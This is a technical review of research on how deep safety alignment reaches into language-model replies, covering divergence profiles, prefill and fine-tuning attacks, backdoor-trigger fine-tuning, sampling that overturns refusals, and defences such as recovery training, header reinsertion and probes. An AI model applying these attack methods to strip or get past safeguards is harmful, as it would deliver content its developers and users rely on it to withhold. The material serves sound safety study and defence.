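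A low hazard can reflect incompetence as well as refusal, so the Telugu result doesn't mean that Qwen3-Next was safer in that language. Telugu was one of its two worst languages on a separate score of how much of each harmful task the agent carried out. Talokar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to imperfect use of tools. The agent took many of the harmful actions, but the results didn't fulfil the request, so no event was recorded.

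Studies of agents' general ability use yet another clock, the time that a task would take a human. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdraws his earlier suggestion that the hazard per human-minute is roughly constant. The new evidence comes from Weibull curves, which have the form

$$S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$$

The hazard falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1, and estimates for the strongest models lie between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time $t$ doubles. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that these curves compare different tasks, so they can't separate a falling hazard within a task from differences between tasks. This is the same selection problem as before, and nobody has recorded when the failures occurred on this time scale.

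### Tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, come closest to a survival curve over the tokens of a reply, though their tasks were reasoning and story writing. They asked how often changing a single token would change the final outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer using its most probable token at each position. At every position, they then tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers.

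An alternative counts as a fork if it shifts the distribution of final answers by more than a set distance. The hazard $h(t)$ is the total probability of the forks at position $t$. No censoring is involved, because the researchers examine every position of a finished answer. The paper's December 2024 version prints the survival function as

$$S(t)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{t}h(j)$$

The standard formula multiplies the factors $1-h(j)$ instead. With a hazard of 0.1 at each of three tokens, the printed formula gives 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so survival rises, while the standard formula gives 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because the paper's curves fall and its average survival at the end of an answer ranges from 0.13 to 0.33 across the seven tasks.

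Those low values suggest that many answers depended on which token the software happened to draw, but the values are rough. Each task had only 30 questions because each question required sampling about a million tokens. The method also weights every continuation by its probability, although sampling already favours probable continuations. A few of the 30 could therefore dominate, and this might make the shifts look larger than they are.

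A fork may also change the outcome from wrong to right, so it is not the same as a failure. With "harmful" and "harmless" as the outcomes, the same procedure would find tokens that affect whether a reply turns harmful, and these may come well before the harm appears. The token-level events in other studies also differ from onset. Jiang and colleagues time the end of a correct or incorrect answer, and Park and colleagues time a change in the scores of refusal words.

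### Moving between clocks

The share of cases with no event by the end of observation varies widely across these studies:

| Study | Observation ends after | Event | Share with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Krishnan and Padman | 8 turns | Wrong answer | 37% of 140 test conversations |
| Topol | 10 attempts | Harmful reply | 48% to 93%, by model |
| Talokar and colleagues (English) | 10 strategies | Completed harmful task | 13% to 74%, by model and prompt type |
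| Bogdanov and colleagues | 20 steps | Early claim | 82% |
| Bigelow and colleagues | The whole answer | Fork to another outcome | 13% to 33%, by task |

These figures can't be used to rank the models because both the events and the units differ. Each attempt contains a whole reply, so the hazard per attempt is the cumulative incidence of harm over all the reply's tokens. A curve over attempts, like ASR, can't show where in a reply the harm begins, no matter how many attempts it includes.

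The studies that measure time in turns or attempts can use a plain Kaplan-Meier curve, because another turn or attempt follows a refusal and the model can still fail. A study that measures time in tokens has to count a completed refusal as a competing event, because the refusal ends the reply.

Other parts of the methods carry over better. The logistic model's separate intercepts can give each early token its own hazard, and stratifying by prompt would keep easily broken prompts from distorting a comparison between two models. Researchers could also sample more replies for prompts that rarely produce harm, as long as they fix the numbers in advance and weight the results to match.

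## Where alignment training changes a model's predictions

Nobody has yet fitted a survival curve to the onset of harmful content, so most of the evidence on where safety training takes effect comes from comparing an aligned model's predictions with its base model's at each token position. Qi and colleagues used this comparison to argue that alignment is shallow, reaching only far enough into the reply to produce a basic refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) splits this idea into two conditions: the model is well aligned over the first few tokens, and its predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's.

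### How far a refusal phrase goes

Starting a reply with a short refusal phrase makes even a base model much safer. Qi and colleagues forced two base models to begin their replies to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with one of five such phrases. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Forced opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
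|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions nearly always open this way on their own (96.1% of the time for Llama-2-7B-Chat). Training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making these openings likely, with the rest of the reply following patterns the base model had already learned.

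Training probably also changed some predictions after the opening words, if only to keep a refusal going. After "I cannot", the base Llama model still gave harmful replies 16.4% of the time, while the aligned model gave none after any of the five opening phrases.

The divergence profile is more direct evidence, because it shows the change concentrated in the first few tokens for both Llama and Gemma. This would explain why so many attacks aim only to start a reply with something like "Sure, here is". Attackers can prefill those words, add an optimised string to the prompt to make them more likely, or keep sampling until a reply opens without a refusal. Qi and colleagues add that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

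### Losing safety in six training steps

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small dataset) can remove refusals very quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also examined which positions drove the change. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on each example token, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability:

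$$-\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss is highest there. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 as the first token, its loss is 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. In the experiment, the first few tokens had the largest losses and the largest gradients, which determine how far each step moves the model's parameters. After a few steps, the predictions for these tokens differed most from those of the original aligned model.

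Fine-tuning on harmless data can do some of the same damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SQL Create Context, which teaches it to write database queries, and on Samsum, which teaches it to summarise chats. After ten steps, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 13.6% with SQL Create Context and 22.1% with Samsum. After more than 600 steps, it had risen only to 14.9% and 25.5%. They suggest that the cause is a mismatch in how replies begin. The aligned model gives a high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning therefore makes large corrections at these positions, which may also disrupt refusals.

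Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, ASR ended at 3.3% instead of 15.4% for the database task, and at 3.8% instead of 23.4% for the summaries. The gradual increase did not help against the 100 harmful examples, where ASR was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without it.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

If safety depends so heavily on the first few tokens, then keeping their predictions close to the aligned model's should protect it during fine-tuning. To test this, Qi and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with

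$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\theta$ denotes the trained parameters, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ is a constant chosen for each position. The objective still improves as the model makes each example token more likely than the aligned model does, but the improvement levels off sooner where $\beta_t$ is large.

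The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. At each position, the new objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The two models are identical when fine-tuning starts, so every weight is 1. Suppose fine-tuning then makes a harmful opening token 100 times as likely as it was. Its weight becomes $2/(1+100^{\beta_t})$. This is 0.0002 for $\beta_t=2$, so the model almost stops learning that token, and 0.77 for $\beta_t=0.1$, so learning continues at about three-quarters of the normal rate.

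Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 from then on. They tested this on the harmful examples and on two other attacks. One trains the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent, and the other trains it to give harmful answers only when the request contains a secret phrase. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of maths problems:

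| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens constrained | $\beta_t=0.1$ everywhere | $\beta_t=2$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 0.5% |
| ASR, obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% | 41.6% | 3.4% |
| ASR, secret phrase present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 74.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 39.4% | 2.1% |

The run with $\beta_t=0.1$ everywhere is the most informative comparison because it differs from the constrained run only at the first five tokens. On the harmful examples, the stronger constraint on those five tokens cut ASR from 86.2% to 4.6%. A strong constraint at every position was even safer, but the model could barely learn the maths task. For Gemma, ASR on the harmful examples fell similarly, from 81.6% under ordinary fine-tuning to 1.9%.

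The method also needs the learning rate to increase gradually at the start. Every weight begins at 1, so the first few steps can break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. Without the ten-step warmup, ASR on the harmful examples was 29.1%.

This is strong evidence that constraining the first five tokens is enough to preserve most refusals when the model opens its own replies. It doesn't show that later tokens stayed safe. The constraint on them was weak and the model was still learning from harmful answers at those positions, so a reply forced past the fifth token could well turn harmful. The ablations also don't test whether a strong constraint on later tokens alone would help.

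This defence suits a company that fine-tunes its models for customers, since an attacker who has the weights can simply use the ordinary objective. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a related method that selects tokens by identity instead of position. The method compares the aligned and base models on replies that the aligned model wrote, finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most, and limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's confidence in them.

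### Profiles of newer models

The same decline appears in a later family of models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI requests fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by token 20.

The KL divergence per token is highest at the first few tokens, but those tokens may not account for most of the total. In Bach and colleagues' profile, the first 20 tokens diverge by 1.8 or less each, so they add up to no more than 36. If the divergence then stayed at 0.5 until token 300, the later tokens would add another 140. That would conflict with a common description of shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues' statement that training uses most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens.

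Bach and colleagues also count *base-favoured tokens*, the vocabulary entries that the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does:

$$B_t=\{v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})>\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\}$$

On harmful requests with openings designed to bypass refusal, they found about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 after about 15 positions. On harmless requests, they found 30 and 25 at the same positions. They interpret the later tokens as base-model preferences that safety training failed to remove.

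That interpretation is doubtful. The set contains tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, so these are the tokens that training made less likely. The set also can't be empty unless the two models agree exactly, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Its most frequent members were an end marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, which have more to do with formatting than with harm. The count also compares a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

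Their decoding experiment is more convincing. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two, which amplifies the changes made by alignment. When four tokens of the reply were forced, this cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The differences that remained after the forced text therefore favoured safe replies, but were often too small to produce one without amplification.

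In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change the shape of the profile by training a model to assess the user's intent and write COMPLY or REFUSE before replying. They compared the model before and after this training, using the same prompt. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded.

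However, the measurement is flawed because the peak "at the decision" matches up positions in two different texts. Ma and colleagues took the position of the decision from the trained model's own replies. But to score all the models on the same text, they used replies from a base model that had not received the special prompt, and those replies would normally contain no assessment or decision.

They obtained better evidence by overwriting the decision in 104 test conversations. When they forced REFUSE, even the model without the extra training replied safely every time, much as a refusal phrase makes a base model's replies safer. When they forced COMPLY, the models with the extra training stayed far safer than those without it. The training had therefore also changed the reply after the decision, although the divergence profile declines there.

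In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with separate rewards for safe reasoning and safe answers. They found that divergence stayed high throughout replies on safety data but was low on general tasks. However, their average at position $k$ includes only replies with at least $k$ tokens. Suppose half of the replies end at token 100 and have a divergence of 0.2 throughout, while the rest run to token 500 with a divergence of 1.0. The average is 0.6 up to token 100 and 1.0 after it, even though the divergence never changes within any reply. Some of the sustained divergence could come from short replies dropping out of the average in this way.

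### What a low divergence leaves open

A low divergence at token 50 shows that training changed little there, but it doesn't show that the model is unsafe there. Small changes can add up over a long reply. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 1% chance of starting a refusal, and the base model has a 0.01% chance. If the two models otherwise agree, the divergence at each position is

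$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036$$

This would look like zero on a chart with a peak of 1.8, but over 100 tokens, the aligned model would start a refusal 63% of the time and the base model 1% of the time.

Real models may do much worse than this. After 40 forced tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies more than half the time, but Qi and colleagues had to let the model continue the text to find that out.

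The decline in divergence between the aligned and base models may not be specific to safety. Qi and colleagues note that Lin and others had earlier found the same decline outside safety contexts. This may be because each new token gives both models more shared context, which makes their predictions more alike. The comparison with a base model also captures everything that instruction tuning changed, including the habit of opening with a friendly phrase. Comparing harmful and harmless replies of similar length would help isolate the part due to safety training.

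Even on harmful requests, much of the divergence concerns style. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a student model differed strongly from its teacher. Tokens relevant to safety made up 29.0% of them and accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest came from function words and other tokens unrelated to safety. The effects of position and wording are also hard to separate, because a word like "I" may have a high average divergence only because it often comes first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where each token appears.

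A signed measure shows the direction of the change, which KL divergence doesn't. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calculates how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Over tokens 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 for the baseline training method and 9.0 for a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline method made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, a substantial change so far into a reply. But a few very strongly suppressed tokens could account for much of that average.

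All these averages depend on the texts the researchers chose. Qi and colleagues' profile uses 330 answers from a single jailbroken model, and answers in another style could give a different curve. An average can also hide large differences between replies. If the divergence at token 50 is 5 in one reply out of ten and zero in the others, the average is 0.5, the same as if it were 0.5 in every reply.

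A model's internal state may also carry information about harm that has little effect on its next-token predictions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through replies, the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, and examined the model's activations at those tokens. These activations clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved deeper into the reply. Activations at the last token of the reply itself did not separate them well.

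A divergence profile requires the full next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model. Outside researchers can't calculate one for a closed model such as Claude, and even with open weights they need the matching base version. To measure a recovery curve, they only need to be able to fix the start of a reply and judge what follows.

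## Whether a model still refuses after a harmful opening

The recovery curve, $r(k)$, shows how often a model still refuses when an experimenter forces the first $k$ tokens of its reply to be harmful. The result depends partly on whether the judge's input includes the forced tokens along with the new ones. If it does, the judge may mark a reply as harmful even when the model added nothing harmful.

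### Most of the loss comes within five tokens

Qi and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same 330 harmful answers that they used for the divergence profile. They counted harmful continuations:

| Forced tokens | Harmful continuations | Rise per added token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 5 | 42.1% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 51.5% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.46 points |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.05 points |

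Nearly three-quarters of the rise comes within the first five tokens. The last 20 tokens add 0.9 points, less than the 2.5-point standard deviation across the three runs at 20 tokens, so the curve has probably levelled off.

The share of harmful continuations levels off well short of 100%. After 40 forced tokens, 43% of continuations still did not count as harmful. This could mean that the model always resists the same 43% of requests, or that it resists every request 43% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly would never succeed on the resistant requests in the first case, but would eventually succeed on every request in the second. If each request had the same 57% chance of a harmful continuation, the share would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The reported standard deviations are lower, from 0.4 to 2.5 points, which weakly suggests that the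 model resists some requests more often than others.

### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer openings and more models. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, refusal rates fell from near 100% to below 10% after 25 forced tokens in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and between 0% and 15% with longer openings.

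Aligned models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with everything. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave each tested model the first $k$ tokens of an answer and searched the next 50 tokens of its continuation for refusal phrases. If $R$ is the position where a refusal begins, they estimated

$$r_{50}(k)=\Pr(k<R\le k+50 \mid \text{first } k \text{ tokens fixed})$$

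The refusal rate within a short window can't exceed $r(k)$, which counts a refusal at any later position, and it may be much lower. A model with a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token after the forced text would refuse within 50 tokens 39.5% of the time and within 500 tokens 99.3% of the time. A short window is a reasonable choice, since an early refusal prevents more harm than a late one, but the resulting curve provides little information about late refusals.

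The phrase search misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly, and it counts harmless but evasive continuations as failures to refuse. A single model could therefore produce both the low refusal rates and Qi and colleagues' 43% if about a third of its continuations neither refused nor gave much help.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that 94% of the replies a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave without refusing, after a short forced opening, were coherent and harmful. The refusal rate fell to 5% or less in four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. It fell less in two larger models, to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters and 15% in one with 14 billion. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that every family of recent public-weight models it tested was also vulnerable.

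All the long openings in *Any-Depth Alignment* came from one misaligned model, whose style may differ from the tested models' own. Unfamiliar text could make a refusal more or less likely, and finding out which would require openings from a second source. An opening's content also changes with its length. The first 25 tokens of a long answer mostly introduce it, while token 500 may fall in the middle of detailed instructions. Comparing openings of equal length but different severity would separate the effect of length from that of content.

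### Which models still accept a prefill

Outside researchers could test Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled replies for that model. Anthropic began restricting prefilling with Claude 4.6, and according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the restriction still applies to both models. Anthropic still runs its own tests for the weakness, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other alignment measures.

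The change can also spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for software that connects developers to several models, describes silent failures when a conversation ended with text in the assistant's turn. The fix adds a user message after that text, so the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the old one. A recovery curve measured through this software would therefore reflect a different situation, and would probably make the model look safer.

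Blocking prefills stops users from supplying a harmful opening, but an attack in the prompt or unlucky sampling can still lead the model to write one itself. The recovery curve is therefore still relevant for models that block prefills.

### Training a model to turn back

If models fail after a harmful opening because training rarely reached those positions, then training at those positions should help. Qi and colleagues tested this with 256 *safety recovery examples*. Each consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $a$, and a refusal $s$ that follows directly, even in the middle of a sentence. Half of the time $k$ was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

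$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \pi_\theta(s\mid x,a_{\le k})\bigr]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful text, without teaching the model to write that text. The second term helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, using harmless requests $x'$ and the original model's replies $y'$.

| Forced tokens | Harmful continuations before | Harmful continuations after |
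|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Retraining reduced general usefulness slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time.

The table shows that writing one token at a time does not make this weakness inevitable. It is less informative about depth, because every tested opening falls within the 100 tokens covered by the training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested longer openings on a Gemma-2-9B model trained by the same method. After 500 forced tokens, the model refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The paper takes this as a sign that such training only moves the failure deeper into the reply. But the ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of the time on the same tests, so recovery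 also generalised well past the positions in the training data.

Attacks that don't force an opening are a stronger test of whether shallow alignment is a common cause, since the training did not target them. Qi and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% for GCG, which searches for a string to add to the prompt, and from 84.3% to 1.0% for an attack that varies the sampling settings. Some of this drop may come from the examples with $k=0$, which are ordinary refusal training.

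*Any-Depth Alignment* compared four prompt attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, and the results depend on the model:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after | Gemma-2-9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 72% → 34% | 56% → 18% |
| AutoDAN | 58% → 2% | 92% → 94% |
| PAIR | 18% → 6% | 70% → 60% |
| TAP | 40% → 6% | 88% → 78% |

The last three attacks rewrite the request in natural language. Recovery training helped against all of them on Llama-2, but it barely helped on Gemma, where a 10-point difference is only five requests. A model can therefore learn to refuse after a forced harmful opening and still comply when the request is disguised. Shallow alignment explains at most part of Gemma's vulnerability to these attacks.

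The new behaviour is also fragile. Fine-tuning the Gemma model for 50 steps on Alpaca, a set of harmless everyday instructions, cut its refusal rate after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%. One likely reason is that training on ordinary instructions teaches the model to continue smoothly from what it has already written, which makes it less likely to break off and refuse.

### Restarting the assistant's turn

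*Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the assistant header, the tokens that open a model's turn, partway through replies. The header also makes the model write as if it were starting a new reply, with the harmful text now part of the earlier conversation.

As a defence, the software would pause the reply at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It would copy the conversation so far, add the header to the copy, and let the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these tokens contained a refusal, the software would end the real reply with that refusal. Otherwise, it would discard the copy and let the real reply continue.

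These are the shares of replies that Gemma-2-9B refused, or that a safety check stopped, after 500 forced tokens:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
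| Probe on the header tokens | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

An approximate version of the header method restored Claude Sonnet 4 to at least 90% refusal at every depth tested.

The first and third rows have the same model parameters and the same 500 harmful tokens, and differ only in whether there is a signal that a new turn has begun. The model could therefore still refuse after 500 harmful tokens. Its training had tied refusal to the start of a turn, as the idea of shallow alignment predicts.

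The experiment doesn't show whether the model refused because of the original request or because of the 500 reply tokens that followed. The request is still in the conversation, so the model may be refusing based on that alone. Lenin and colleagues' first guard had a similar problem because it mostly classified the request instead of the reply. A useful control would pair a harmful request with a harmless reply, insert the header, and count refusals.

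Interrupting the text may also explain part of the effect by itself. Kwon found that some strong interventions on a model's internal state fully restored refusal even when they carried no information about harm, apparently because they interrupted the text.

The probe in the last row is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at an inserted header token and applies a threshold. It doesn't need the model to write a refusal, so its figures measure detection rather than recovery. The researchers trained it on the first 500 tokens of replies, but it still flagged nearly all harmful text at 2,500 tokens.

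A model may not refuse even when a probe can detect that its reply is harmful. Under the four prompt attacks on AdvBench, the average success rate against Mistral's Ministral-8B was 98% with no defence, 60% with the inserted header and 2% with the probe. For most of these attacks, the activations at the header contained enough information to identify the reply as harmful, but the model did not refuse.

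The probe may have learned to recognise a GPT model's style, because its harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model and its harmless ones from two public collections of conversations. If so, its near-perfect scores at 2,500 tokens would be inflated, since the forced openings came from a model of the same kind. But style can't explain the result for Ministral, because in that test the attacked model wrote the harmful text itself. The probe also flagged only 0.4% of replies to XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

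The signal that the probe detects survives fine-tuning better than refusal does. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful replies that began with 100 forced tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

Kwon's results also suggest that a forced opening leaves a model's information about the request intact. In the four smaller models, an internal measure of harm was about as high for the requests they answered after a forced opening as for those they normally refused. A language model processes text from left to right, so a forced opening can't change what the model has already computed about the request. Forced openings had a similar effect on a base model with no safety training, which suggests that they work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, though a small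 part of the effect may be specific to safety training.

Kwon also tested where in the reply the signal matters. Strengthening it over the forced text and the next 18 tokens restored refusal in 41% of cases. Strengthening it over only the first half of that stretch restored refusal in 42%, while strengthening it over only the second half did so in just 6%, even at double strength. In that small model, the signal had to act within roughly the first dozen tokens to change the outcome.

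### Refusals lost to random sampling

A model can also leave its refusal opening by chance, without any forced text. The risk grows with *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 99% and a compliant one 1%. At a temperature of 2, the compliant opening rises to

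$$\frac{\sqrt{0.01}}{\sqrt{0.01}+\sqrt{0.99}}\approx 9.1\%$$

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 prompts in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of those prompts on average. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those initially refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

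Their remedy starts with a short greedy trial:

1. The software generates a reply greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature.
3. If the text still matches, the software finishes the greedy reply and returns it as a refusal.

This raised the average to 98.3%. Most trials end after a few tokens, so answering prompts that the model doesn't refuse took only 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Those answers are exactly as varied as with ordinary sampling, because the trial text never becomes part of them.

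The method works because refusals are so predictable. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts with the same four words. Even before the first word, a linear classifier on the activations at the last prompt token ranked a refused prompt above an answered one at least 99.2% of the time. Yet Qi and colleagues overturned many refusals by forcing five tokens, so an outcome that is highly predictable at position 0 can still depend on the first few tokens.

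Howard and colleagues also provide a rare count of recoveries without forced text. Their list of openings missed about 8% of refusals on average, and only 4.3% of the missed ones began as if complying and declined later, which implies that roughly 0.4% of greedy refusals started with compliance. This share can't serve as an estimate of $r(k)$, because it is low partly due to models refusing from the first token and having nothing to recover from. The replies were also at most 128 tokens long, so the count leaves out any later recoveries.

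The method returns the whole greedy refusal, so it doesn't show whether protecting only the first few tokens would be enough. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It mixes another model's next-token scores into those of Llama-3.1-8B. The gain in safety levelled off when the mixing reached a depth of six tokens, and extending it to 20 added little.

But a protected opening has to depend on the request. When *ALIGNBEAM* forced every reply to begin with a refusal, a judge rated 99.0% of the replies to AdvBench as correct, but refusals of harmless requests in another test rose from 10% to 29%. Howard and colleagues avoid these extra refusals by following the model's own greedy decision, so their method adds no protection on harmful prompts that the model would answer under greedy decoding.

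### What a late refusal is worth

If a model refuses only after 500 harmful tokens, a user who is watching the reply appear has already read about 375 words of harmful text. On a recovery curve, this refusal still counts as a success, with the same weight as a refusal at token 6.

How much a refusal helps also depends on who wrote the opening. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplied the first $k$ tokens and learns nothing from them, so a refusal at token $k+1$ withholds everything they wanted from the model. If a disguised request led the model to write those tokens itself, the same refusal may come after most of the damage. Because $r(k)$ would be the same in both cases, researchers who plot it for the second case should also report how many harmful tokens reached the user.

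Software that checks a reply as it is generated can also stop it too late. With a check every 100 tokens, up to 100 harmful tokens can appear before even a perfect probe detects them. Checking every 25 tokens reduces this to 25 tokens, or about 19 words. *Any-Depth Alignment* used the shorter interval in its tests of prompt attacks, but it counted an attack as a failure if any check stopped the reply, however late. The 2% attack success rate for Ministral therefore doesn't account for harmful text that appeared before the stop. The software could withhold each stretch of text until it has been checked, which would add a short delay. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could still remove the checks.

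## Why training acts mostly on early tokens

Safety training changes a model's predictions most over the first few reply tokens, even though its examples and rewards cover whole replies. One explanation is that the opening usually determines whether a reply will be harmful, so later tokens have little effect on the reward. Another is that the base model can already finish a refusal once the reply has begun with one.

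### How each token changes the expected harm

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Robin Young (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this form of preference alignment, the model writes replies, a scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For a fixed request, Young gives each complete reply a harm score from 0 to 1.

Let $v(t)$ be the expected score after the first $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the same $v(t)$ that dated when harm is decided. It starts at $v(0)$, the expected harm before the model has written anything, and ends at the reply's actual score. Any single token can raise or lower it, but the average over all possible next tokens equals the current value:

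$$\mathbb{E}[v(t)\mid y_{<t}]=v(t-1)$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which changes with every bet but has no tendency to rise or fall.

Let $\Delta_t=v(t)-v(t-1)$ be the change at token $t$. The final score is $v(0)$ plus all the changes. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

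$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{Harm})=\sum_t I_t,\qquad I_t=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. Dividing it by the total variance gives the share that the token settles.

For example, suppose the first token begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and begins compliance with probability 0.1. A refusal is harmless. After compliance, the second token makes the reply harmful with probability 0.8.

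| Reply | Probability | $v(0)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies, harmful | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 |
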